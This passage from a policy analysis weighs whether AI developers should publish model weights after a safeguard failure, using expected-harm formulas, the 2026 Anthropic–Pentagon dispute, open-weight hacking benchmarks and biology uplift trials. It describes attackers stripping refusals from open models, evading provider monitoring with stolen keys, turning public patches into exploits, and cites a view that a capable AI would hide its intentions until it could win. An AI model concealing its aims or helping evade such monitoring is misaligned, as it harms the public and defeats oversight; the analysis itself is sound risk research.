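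Commey assumes, for illustration, that a sophisticated adversary, such as a state or a large criminal group, takes about 1.05 years on average to steal or copy the withheld model or build a substitute, and that ordinary defenders take about 1.43 years. After one year, an adversary would then have a 39% chance of still lacking the model or a substitute, and a defender would have a 50% chance. If the model is equally useful to both, publishing it helps defenders more than it helps these adversaries. But Commey also considers opportunistic attackers, who would use a dangerous model only if it were easy to get. They gain the most from publication because they have almost no other way to obtain one.

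Commey then compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions: hosted access only, early access for defenders followed by publication, publication with safeguards, and publication with almost none. Each policy was best under some combinations. Hosted access was best in 2.5% of the combinations where opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% of those where it was in the highest. These shares are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose, but they show how much the best policy can change with the level of opportunistic misuse.

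### A condition for publishing

A developer that suspects a safeguard failure also has to allow for a false alarm. Publication lowers the expected harm only if:

**p × G > c × L**

- **p** is the chance that the trigger is genuine, for example that someone really has stolen the weights.
- **G** is the harm that publication would then avert.
- **c** is the harm that earlier public access adds each month.
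- **L** is the number of months until equally capable weights would be public anyway.

Publication brings the benefit on the left only if the alarm is true, but the public bears the harm on the right either way. Suppose that G is 100, c is 5 and L is 6, in arbitrary units of harm. Publication then causes 30 units of harm, so it is worthwhile only if p is above 0.3. If p is 0.5, the expected benefit is 50, and publishing is worthwhile. If p is 0.2, the expected benefit is only 20, and publishing does more harm than good.

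The result depends heavily on L. If equal weights are 12 months away instead of six, the break-even chance rises to 60%. At 20 months or more, publication doesn't help even if the developer is certain that the alarm is true. This is a problem for the exclusive-access argument, because a model far ahead of anything public is both the most dangerous for one group to hold alone and the most harmful to publish early.

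G should include only the harm that would remain after reversible responses. If withdrawing the model would prevent 80 of the 100 units, publication would prevent at most the other 20, which is less than the harm it would cause. The monthly harm from publication, c, is the added misuse minus whatever defenders and researchers gain. Some supporters of open weights think c is zero or negative for most models. If they are right about a particular model, its developer should publish it immediately, whether or not a safeguard has failed.

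The average monthly harm, c, can depend heavily on the estimated chance of a rare catastrophe. Suppose that four of the five monthly units come from ordinary crime, and one comes from a 0.01% monthly chance of a disaster that does 10,000 units of harm. If the true chance is 0.1%, c rises to 14, and six months of early access does 84 units of harm instead of 30. Few developers could tell those two chances apart. Estimates of G have the same weakness, since a successful coup could also do enormous and lasting damage, so the comparison should include extreme outcomes on both sides.

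The monthly harm can also change after publication. It may fall as defenders repair their software, or rise as users find better ways to run the model. *Superintelligence Strategy* uses the term "capability overhang" for the second possibility, in which later improvements make a published model much more capable than it appeared in safety tests. L is also based on the assumption that equal weights will become public at some point. If governments would otherwise have prevented that, the extra harm continues indefinitely. Commey allows for some of this by adding a one-time harm for publication, because nobody can recall the copies.

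### Testing the four kinds of failure

Outsiders who jailbreak a hosted model don't gain exclusive access that publication could end, so G is close to zero. The condition then fails for any positive c, even if the developer is certain that the jailbreak works.

Theft is a closer call. When a state already has an adequate substitute, perhaps because it stole one, Commey calculates that publishing with safeguards is better than withholding if

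Δb + Δh − Δm > ρ × ΔI

Here Δh is the harm that defenders prevent each year with the published model, Δb is the yearly gain to other users, and Δm is the added misuse by opportunists. On the right, ΔI is the one-time harm from losing control of the copies, which the discount rate ρ converts to a yearly amount. The comparison leaves out the thief, who has the same abilities whether or not the model is published.

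Commey's calculation assumes that hosted access reaches far fewer defenders than publication would. A developer could narrow that gap by giving the model to more defenders. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), which treats release as a game between a developer, a defender and an attacker, supports early access for defenders. For each new model it examined, it ran 150 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs. Giving defenders the model first was the best choice in 80% to 95% of the simulations, depending on the model, and the share was highest for Anthropic's step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

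These simulations assume that early access leaves the attacker one generation behind, but a thief already has the new model. Even without a theft, a head start works only if defenders finish their repairs before the attacker catches up. In Commey's example, defenders need two years on average and adversaries need three months. A one-year head start then succeeds about 11% of the time, and an unlimited one would barely do better. After a theft, defenders have no head start over the thief, but they can still repair their systems before anyone else gets the model. The case for publication is therefore strongest when the thief threatens many organisations that the developer can't reach directly, and few other people would misuse the model.

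If the developer's own leaders are misusing the model, G could be very large, because they can also block any patch or withdrawal. But p is hard to estimate. An employee who learns that an executive has demanded an unrestricted copy may not be able to tell a plot from a secret but legitimate project. The same problem arises when a government takes control, since much of its work is classified. In both cases, G also depends on whether anyone else could use the published weights to stop the people in charge.

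### Weights without computing power

Even after publication, the group that held the model keeps its advantage in chips, staff and training methods. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Commey notes that its developer, Moonshot, recommends running it on at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips used for AI. A company with a million such chips could run more than 15,000 installations of that size, while a university with 100 could run one. A newspaper without chips would have to rent them, possibly from the company it was investigating.

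In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander writes that he and others objected to OpenAI's original plan to be open because they expected AI to consist of algorithms that could leak, so anyone with an open model could become a leading developer. He now finds openness less frightening because AI also needs computing power, so people with open weights can "use it but not improve upon it". That limit is reassuring when it applies to criminals, but it also applies to courts, opposition parties and small countries, which makes publication a weaker check on whoever owns the chips.

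New users need time to learn to use a published model effectively, while the group that held it is already running it. Commey tested delays of up to nine months between publication and effective use. At the starting values, immediate publication did better than giving defenders a head start only if defenders could use the model effectively sooner than sophisticated adversaries could.

If publication would prevent only a quarter of a 100-unit harm because the other side has few chips, G is 25. If publication would also cause 30 units of harm, it is a mistake even if the trigger is certainly genuine. The shortage of chips matters much more when the misuse depends on scale, as when a leader replaces thousands of officials with copies of a model, than when it depends on surprise. For example, a single installation of the published model might find the software flaw that a plotter meant to exploit,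 and a repair would then protect everyone who installed it.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The 2026 dispute over military use of Claude is the nearest real case of a government trying to take control of a model. The Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, since March 2025. Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI would make possible.

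The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes Anthropic's restrictions as purely contractual. The company could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and could not alter or shut down a model already in use. On 24 February, Hegseth threatened either to use the Defense Production Act or to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for companies that might let an adversary sabotage military systems. He chose the designation three days later, and President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

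Suppose that Anthropic had promised to publish Claude if a government tried to take control of it. Publication would almost certainly not have prevented the uses Anthropic feared, because the Pentagon did not depend on Claude. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors. The Pentagon's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists eight companies that agreed to provide AI for "lawful operational use", including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft but not Anthropic.

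Publication would also have given the Pentagon a copy that it could retrain without Anthropic's contract. Open models suit a military that doesn't want to depend on a supplier. TechSpot reports that the deal with Nvidia centres on its open Nemotron models, which the Pentagon can inspect and adapt to defence uses. Another of the eight, Reflection, is a startup that makes open-source AI, according to DW. The June 2026 memorandum on AI systems that companies could disable requires security agencies to write protections into their contracts, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*. An agency that runs downloaded weights on its own computers doesn't need such a contract.

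Giving citizens the same model would do little to offset state surveillance, because the state's advantage also comes from its records and legal powers. In *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, an OpenAI researcher imagines the US tax agency replacing its staff with AI, so that its leaders could investigate large numbers of political enemies. Each AI agent might handle its case properly without being able to tell that the agency had chosen the target for political reasons. The researcher thinks current models may already be close to doing much of this work. A citizen who downloaded Claude would get neither the tax records nor the power to investigate, but other governments that have both could use the model to start similar programmes.

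Publication could also have made autonomous weapons easier to build. The researcher thinks a large model in a data centre is a poor fit for an autonomous drone, because the drone has to keep working when an enemy jams its communications and so needs a model on board. Claude would probably be too large to run on a drone, but a weapons maker with its weights could use them to train a smaller model, and Anthropic would have no way to notice.

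The researcher prefers safeguards that the developer runs itself. OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon allows OpenAI to build in technical protections and send its own engineers, and the researcher says both sides understand that the deal rules out domestic mass surveillance. Because such surveillance involves so many requests, the government would have to get past the protections repeatedly without detection. Commenters were less confident, and one pointed out that each request could look like ordinary data analysis. That commenter thought it would be a stretch to give OpenAI even a 50% chance of stopping a Pentagon that acted in bad faith. If that is right, a developer has little control over a government customer, but publishing the model would remove even that.

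Publication might have helped journalists and activists resist surveillance, but they could already pay to use Claude or download another model. Publication could lower the expected harm if a government held the only very powerful model and shut out its courts, its legislature and every other country. Allied governments with their own chips could then use the published weights to defend themselves. A release trigger meant for that situation would have to require exclusive control, because a trigger that required only pressure on a developer would also have been met in February 2026.

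### The value of waiting

The dispute also changed direction quickly. Within three days of threatening to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, the government ordered its agencies to stop using it, although the Pentagon had up to six months to do so. By April the company was discussing cooperation on Mythos with the White House, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun using it.

The courts were slower, and the district court ruled in August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. In September a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a separate designation under a different law, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to rehear the case. If Anthropic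 had published Claude in February, it would have been responding to a takeover that did not happen, and no court could have reversed the publication.

The benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known is called option value. The earlier example can show how large it might be. With p at 0.5, publishing immediately has an expected benefit of 50 and a cost of 30, for a net gain of 20. Now suppose that the developer withdraws the model and investigates for a month, after which it knows whether the alarm was true:

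- If the alarm was false, the developer keeps the weights private. It has lost a month of business but caused no lasting harm.
- If the alarm was true, it publishes. Suppose that 10 units of harm occurred during the investigation. Publication still averts 90 units and costs only 25, because equal weights are now five months away, so the net gain is 65.

Each outcome has a 50% chance, so waiting has an expected gain of 32.5, compared with 20 for publishing immediately. With p at 0.2, publishing immediately has a net loss of 10, while waiting has an expected gain of 13. Meeting the condition p × G > c × L therefore doesn't justify publishing today unless the developer also expects waiting to be worse.

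Waiting can be worse than publishing. In the 50% example, waiting loses its advantage if the month allows more than 35 units of harm that publication would have prevented. It also fails if the person misusing the model can use the time to destroy other copies or dismiss the people who would publish them. It gains little if the investigation is unlikely to reveal much, as may happen when the suspects run the company.

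### When several people can publish

A developer might give copies of the weights to several trusted people so that its leaders could not block publication. But each extra person increases the chance that someone publishes by mistake. Suppose that ten people can each publish alone, and that publishing would be wrong. If each independently has a 5% chance of publishing anyway, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

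The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse. It arises when any member of a group can act for everyone and the others can't reverse the action. The decision then falls to whoever is most convinced that publication is right, and that person is also the most likely to have overestimated its benefits. Even careful, well-meaning people can therefore produce a bad result. The same problem affects separate companies that each adopt a publication rule, since one company's restraint can't make up for another's mistake.

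If two of the ten must agree, the chance of a mistaken release falls to about 9%, and if three must agree, to about 1%. Even with three required, a leader who wanted to prevent a justified release would have to stop eight of the ten. These figures assume that people make their mistakes independently, but a forged record of a break-in could fool all ten at once.

### Waiting for a first disaster

Alexander would rather wait until open-weight models have done some damage than seek a ban now, because he thinks people dislike preparing for disasters but react strongly once one has begun. He therefore thinks AI safety advocates should press for early action only when the first disaster would come too late for people to respond. He includes an AI takeover in that category, because a capable AI would hide its intentions until it was ready to win, but he excludes criminal hacking because he expects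 governments to act long before society collapses.

Alexander applies the same reasoning to biological attacks. Before AI makes terrorists a thousand times more effective, it will make them twice as effective. The median number of deaths in Wikipedia's list of biological attacks by non-state groups is zero, so the first sign of AI's help might be an anthrax mailing that kills two people instead of one. He thinks that would be enough to make the government act. He acknowledges that such attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so quickly, that perhaps nobody will attempt one while AI offers only a little help. But he expects AI to make attacks more frequent too, and thinks hacking alone would get people's attention.

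A ban can stop developers from publishing the next model, but people will keep the models they have already downloaded. Alexander's argument therefore holds only if the models already public when the ban begins are not dangerous enough to cause a much larger disaster. If developers publish a stronger model every six months and the first attacker takes 18 months to prepare, three stronger models will be available by the time of the attack, and a ban would leave all of them in circulation.

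As he points out, people can use open weights but not improve them. This offers some protection, because a ban would roughly cap the level of AI that criminals could run, though that level would still rise somewhat if better tools kept getting more out of the same weights. Governments could also defend against existing copies, for example by repairing software, but biological defences could take years, as Amodei warned.

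Alexander expects the closed models' lead to provide time to prepare. A developer that published its best model after a safeguard failure would give up that time. It would also skip the gradual increase in danger that his argument depends on, so the first disaster might not be small.

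## What open-weight models have given attackers and defenders

Until recently, people arguing about how much damage the models already in circulation could do relied mainly on hypothetical cases. In August 2026 Z.AI published GLM-5.3 after a short delay, and testers soon found that it could build software attacks about as well as a model that Anthropic had kept from general release. The public has now had GLM-5.3 for about three months, long enough to test some of the earlier arguments about hacking. For biological weapons, the best evidence still comes from experiments with volunteers.

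### Marginal risk as a comparison

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* defines the marginal risk of publishing a model as the harm it adds to what people could already do. A criminal's ability to write a fraudulent email with a model is little evidence of such harm, because the criminal could have written the email anyway. To assess marginal risk, an analyst picks one specific threat, estimates how much of that harm people could do without the model, and looks at the defences that already limit it. The analyst then considers what the model adds and how easily defenders could adapt.

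In the email example, banks and mail providers already run checks that work no matter who wrote the message, so a model that writes slightly better messages gives attackers little. They gain more from a model that lets one person hold thousands of patient conversations with victims at once, because the labour required used to limit that kind of fraud.

The baseline for judging a new open-weight model includes search engines, older open-weight models that attackers can download, and hosted models they can reach through false accounts or stolen credentials. If the new model only matches these, it gives attackers privacy and a lower price but no new skill.

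The baseline also differs between people. Only selected organisations could use Anthropic's Mythos Preview, available from April 2026, so it did not change the baseline for most criminals. The baseline also rises with each release. Once GLM-5.3 was public, another model of equal ability would have added very little risk. The first developer to publish at a new level of ability is therefore responsible for most of the added risk, and later developers can truthfully report that their models add almost none.

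### How far open models trail at hacking

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published its first estimate of the frontier lag in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models and put the lag at 4 to 7 months. The institute had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

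The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks. The easiest need some technical background, and the hardest usually need a security expert with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it.

The higher figure comes from longer tests, in which a model must get through a simulated computer network without human help. One network imitates a company with about 20 machines. Getting through it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released just under seven months earlier. AISI gives this result less weight because it has only a few such networks. The networks also have no staff watching for intruders, so a model that does well on them might fail against a well-defended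 company.

Open models were also cheaper. A full run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore make up for some of an open model's weakness by running it more often.

AISI cautioned that its estimate was not a prediction of whether open models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a later version of Mythos Preview completed the whole company network test in six of ten attempts. GLM-5.3 came out a few weeks after AISI's warning. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) places it level with the closed models of six to seven months earlier on an index of hacking ability kept by the research group Epoch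 AI.

The frontier lag gives a rough value for L, the number of months until equally capable weights would be public anyway. In the earlier example, publication would avert 100 units of harm and cause five units a month. With a four-month lag, publishing is worthwhile if the alarm has more than a 20% chance of being genuine. A seven-month lag raises that threshold to 35%.

But these estimates compare only models that developers have released to at least some customers. A thief or a disloyal executive would want the strongest model inside the company, which may be months ahead of anything in the comparison, so L would be longer for that model.

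### What GLM-5.3 can do

Epoch AI distinguishes finding a flaw in software from building an exploit, a working attack that uses the flaw. AI models learned to find flaws well before they learned to build exploits. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 several hundred attempts to exploit flaws the model had found in Firefox, and it succeeded twice. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. Anthropic was worried enough by this increase to restrict access to Mythos Preview.

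In the Anthropic study *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues compared Mythos Preview with Z.AI's GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, according to *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* (2026), an article about the study by the web-hosting company Donweb. If both models had the same number of attempts, the difference could easily be chance. Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3 gave malicious people significantly greater capabilities, partly because its built-in protections were weak, but that defenders could benefit too.

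Anthropic sells closed models and competes with Z.AI, so it had a commercial interest in that conclusion, but other testers found much the same. In an assessment published on 17 September, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI safety institute found the model's ability to develop exploits to be more than double its predecessor's. The security research firm Irregular tested the model on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model.

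One public test, ExploitBench, shows the rise over a few months. It gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages, and scores how far the model gets towards a complete exploit. The figures below come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI's later work on Kimi K3, and Z.AI's own results, which the journalists Baptista and Chen reported.

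| Model | Weights | First available | Score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | April 2026 | 40.7% | CAISI |
| Mythos Preview | Closed | April 2026, to selected organisations | 57.2% | CAISI |
| Mythos 5 | Closed | June 2026, to selected organisations | 78.0% | Z.AI |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | June 2026 | 21.4% | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | Open | July 2026 | 32% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | August 2026 | 54.4% | Z.AI |

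CAISI and Z.AI may have run the test differently, so the near tie between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview is only approximate. The gap between GLM-5.3 and Mythos 5 is more reliable. A timed test gave a similar result, with GLM-5.3 completing 130 attack-development tasks in six hours and Mythos 5 completing 247. The two models were about equally good at finding flaws.

CAISI switched off the closed models' outer filters before measuring their ability. Those filters apply to ordinary customers, and most people cannot use a Mythos model at all. GLM-5.3 may therefore have been the most useful hacking model available in September to an attacker without special access, even though more capable models existed.

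### Attacks since the weights became public

In early October Nathan Lambert argued that the warnings had not come true. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for more than a month, yet he saw "little public evidence that much has changed". He thought the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. Hacking, already on the rise, would have increased faster, but the level of danger would not have changed suddenly.

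The rest of October was worse than Lambert had expected. Companies disclosed so many critical flaws in widely used software, including the code-hosting service GitLab, that people began to call the month "Black October". On 30 October, Lambert (2026) revisited his argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*. He still largely agreed with it but was nervous, and he no longer thought "fine" was the right word for an expensive period in which the whole industry would have to change how it maintains software. He noted that the damage had so far mostly been limited to companies that run large digital products and had not reached public infrastructure.

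Many of the October reports concerned the discovery of flaws rather than actual attacks. A rise in disclosures can even be a good sign if defenders are the ones finding the flaws.

The theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance that month is poor evidence about open weights. The thieves hijacked one of Binance's own AI tools, and the security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that the other steps needed no AI. The Record reported in November that the FBI had blamed North Korea for the theft.

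On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers had combined automated tools with either cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek.

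The British warning is better evidence that open models have helped real attackers than the FBI's description, "AI-enabled", because it lists open models as one of two sources, while the FBI's term covers both. The whole rise shouldn't be attributed to open models, because the other source is resold access. This usually means that someone else has ended up with a customer's account or key for a hosted model, and publishing or withholding weights doesn't affect that.

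GLM-5.3 could explain the rise, which began within weeks of the model's publication on 28 August. A general improvement in AI tools over the same period could also explain it. To separate the two, investigators would have to find out which model each attacker used, but a model running on an attacker's own computers leaves no record with its developer.

Lambert's October argument has the same weakness. Attacks that use GLM-5.3 are hard to trace to it, so the absence of publicly attributed attacks is not very reassuring. Still, a disaster on the scale some people predicted would have been visible whichever model caused it, and none had occurred by early December. The evidence so far supports his description of an acceleration, though attackers have had only three months to learn to use the model.

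### Misuse of closed models

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives some idea of how much of this would have happened without open weights. It describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in which all the attackers were using a closed model on a monitored service.

One of them, whom Anthropic links to Russian state espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The attacker stole designs from makers of drone parts and more than 300,000 national identity records from an authority in North Africa. AI did much of the routine work, including checking whether security products had detected the attacker's tools and rebuilding any that had been detected.

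Anthropic also found several people it suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands money not to publish it. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider and the data of about 200 customers from another company. One attacker used a victim's stolen key to Anthropic's service for roughly three weeks. Any check on the account holder during that time would have found a legitimate business.

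According to Anthropic, a lone operator could now run a campaign against many victims that would have needed a skilled team a year earlier. Attackers did this with Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6. Publishing a model at that level therefore gives attackers less than it might appear to, because they could already do a lot of damage with rented access to closed models.

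Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Fable or any Mythos model. The period was short, because Fable 5 launched in June and was offline for part of that month, but the finding suggests that restricted access and filters kept most attackers from using the company's strongest models. Existing misuse of these models is close to zero, so publishing one would add much more than publishing a weaker model would.

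Nobody can fairly compare the number of cases involving closed models with the number involving open ones. Anthropic found these cases because it could see what its customers were doing, and it chose the most notable ones to describe. No developer can compile a similar report on a model that people run privately.

Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, thinks that hosted models deterred attackers because providers could see their activity. Attackers had to keep replacing their accounts, and if they were discovered later, the logs would expose their methods and targets. GLM-5.2, by contrast, could run privately on eight high-end chips, and removing its refusals would be trivial. He expected criminals to set up businesses hosting open models, as they already sell stolen passwords and malware.

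A reader of the essay was surprised that criminals had not made more use of DeepSeek's earlier open models, and suggested that large models are still hard to run. Criminals can avoid that difficulty by renting computers, but then the provider might be watching them. This would help explain why the British centre found attackers using resold access as well as open models. Using a monitored service through someone else's account gives a criminal some of the cover of a private model until the developer notices.

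### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Defenders have used the same abilities. Project Glasswing began on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview (Chmura, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, 2026). The participating organisations later found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues.

Z.AI tested GLM-5.3 on 269 software projects and found 2,436 flaws. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that 1,097 of them were of medium to high severity, and that some had been there for about 40 years. An attacker with an equally good model could have found the same flaws, so defenders benefit from each one they find and fix first.

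Fixing flaws takes longer than finding them, and how much longer depends on who maintains the software. Mozilla had fixed all the flaws from Anthropic's Opus 4.6 experiment by the next version of Firefox. Saxe wrote in June that defenders were fixing the flaws they found with leading models far faster than attackers were exploiting new ones. By the end of October, however, Lambert was citing reports that the people who respond to attacks were under strain. Many widely used programs also depend on a few volunteers, and receiving a hundred valid bug reports at once is a burden for them, even though the reports are useful.

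Even when an open-source project fixes a flaw promptly, attackers can read the published fix and work out what was wrong, often before users have received the update. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 did this successfully against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. The fastest success took 12 hours. Each cost about $1,000 in computing, although the research had cost more than $100,000 by then.

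Similar attempts on Chrome failed after about the same total spending. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions also relied on a separate, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in its 27 October release. As Lambert points out, an exploit is only one stage of an attack, and a criminal would still have had to bring victims to a website that contained it.

Ament and colleagues advise software makers to keep fixes private until they can deliver them, and to deliver them faster. Firefox and Chrome already send out weekly updates, but that may not be fast enough against a model that needs less than two days. The experiment also suggests a drawback to giving defenders a head start with a closed model. They use it to produce many repairs, and people with a weaker open model can use each published repair to work out where to look for flaws.

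### Whether hacking favours attack or defence

An attacker needs only one usable flaw, so a defender has to repair every serious one. But a defender who finds a flaw can remove it for everyone who installs the update, and an intruder still has to get past other protections and avoid detection. Better AI helps with all of these tasks. Ament and colleagues decline to say which side gains more overall, and the autumn's events don't settle the question.

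It is clearer that some defenders benefit more than others. A large browser maker can find flaws, fix them and deliver the fixes within weeks. A hospital with old equipment and no security staff stays exposed to a flaw until it installs the fix. Chmura predicted in April that attacks on known but unrepaired flaws would increase, and the British centre described roughly that seven months later. Publishing a strong model does little for that hospital, which lacks staff and money, but attackers can use the model against it immediately.

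Writers who agree that open models will keep improving draw different conclusions. A column in Lawfare argues that governments should prepare for anyone being able to run a model as capable as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. It says they should focus on stronger defences, because keeping such models from attackers is "an unwinnable battle." Saxe wants many more defenders to have the best closed models, even if some attackers gain access too. Neither proposal requires a developer to publish its strongest model. AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders with closed models to prepare.

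Project Glasswing shows why that time matters. Suppose thieves had copied Mythos Preview in April and a failure rule had required Anthropic to publish it. All defenders would have had the model, not only Glasswing's partners. But attackers everywhere would also have had it, nearly five months before GLM-5.3 and with thousands of flaws still unrepaired. Lambert may well be right that the world would have coped, but to justify publication, a developer would also need to show that it was better than leaving the model with the thieves.

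That would be easiest to show if the thieves were attacking many organisations that Anthropic could not reach quickly, such as small utilities. Even then, publication would help only if the utilities could act on the model's findings, and the autumn's experience suggests that many could not.

### What AI adds for a novice in biology

AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking results. The baseline is different in biology, because making a dangerous virus takes materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. The Carnegie primer on if-then commitments suggested measuring what AI adds by giving novices harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, and researchers have since run such a trial.

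In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups in the summer of 2025. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading AI models. Both groups worked on tasks that together resembled producing a virus in a laboratory. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, so the models made no measurable difference to the main result.

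However, the AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks and tended to get further in the tasks it did not finish. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was from 0.74, which would mean AI reduced the chance of success, to 2.62. Only about nine people in the whole trial completed the sequence, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

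The results were very different for tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested people without specialist training on eight sets of biological problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The researchers had experts' scores for four of the sets, and the novices with AI did better than the experts on three of them.

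The two results are compatible. Models can explain a procedure and correct a plan, but in 2025 they could not make up for a beginner's lack of practical skill in the laboratory. That limit protects the public less against a trained biologist, who already has the skill and may lack only some specialised knowledge. It may also weaken as models get better at diagnosing failed experiments from a description or a photograph.

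Open-weight models have since overtaken the models used in both trials. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025, so by June 2026 anyone could download a more capable model than the laboratory volunteers had used. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biological questions than American models did, and in more detail, although it did not check whether the answers were correct. The laboratory trial is good evidence that publishing a mid-2025 model would have added little biological risk, but it can't show that the same is true of a model published today.

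### Why biological defence takes longer

Software makers can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, but protecting people from a new virus takes much longer. After scientists identify the virus, they have to design a vaccine, test it on thousands of people, manufacture it and persuade the public to take it. With COVID-19, almost everything went well at the start. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine that December. Producing and distributing enough doses for the world took much longer, and meanwhile the virus kept spreading.

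AI may speed up vaccine design, but design was already the quick part. Trials take months because researchers have to wait to see who falls ill, and factories take time to build. An attacker wouldn't need a factory, because each infected person can pass the virus on. The attacker would also have the advantage of surprise, because people might carry the infection for days before a doctor noticed anything unusual.

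The measures that could work before an attack are slow for other reasons. Governments could require companies to screen orders for dangerous DNA, stockpile protective equipment, and improve the air in public buildings. These measures need money, legislation or construction, and a screening rule in one country does little if customers can order from another. By contrast, Mozilla needed no legislation to repair the flaw that Ament and colleagues reported, and its users only had to install an update.

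A short head start helps defenders much less in biology than in software. Glasswing's partners found thousands of software flaws in five months, but that would not be enough time to rebuild a country's ventilation or test a new vaccine. Early publication is therefore more dangerous in biology, because the public would be exposed for years before defences caught up. A frontier lag of a few months also offers little protection on its own if another developer is going to publish an equally capable model anyway.

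A developer cannot publish a model's hacking ability and withhold its knowledge of biology, because both are in the same weights. If thieves stole a model that was strong in both, the experience with GLM-5.3 might suggest that the public could cope with more hacking. The developer would still have to decide whether publishing the model to end the thieves' advantage in hacking was worth giving everyone its help with biology too.

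## Whether safeguards can survive publication

A developer that wants to publish a model without its knowledge of weapons has to change the model's weights, because people who download it can ignore any safeguard outside the weights. The longest-lasting methods researchers have tried must start before or during training, so a developer can't add them in the days after a theft.

### What a download leaves behind

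Filters, monitoring and account bans depend on the developer's service, so they do not apply to a downloaded copy. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works against child sexual abuse material, found that offenders prefer open models for generating such images because the models run offline, with little chance of moderation or detection (cited in Casper, 2025, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*).

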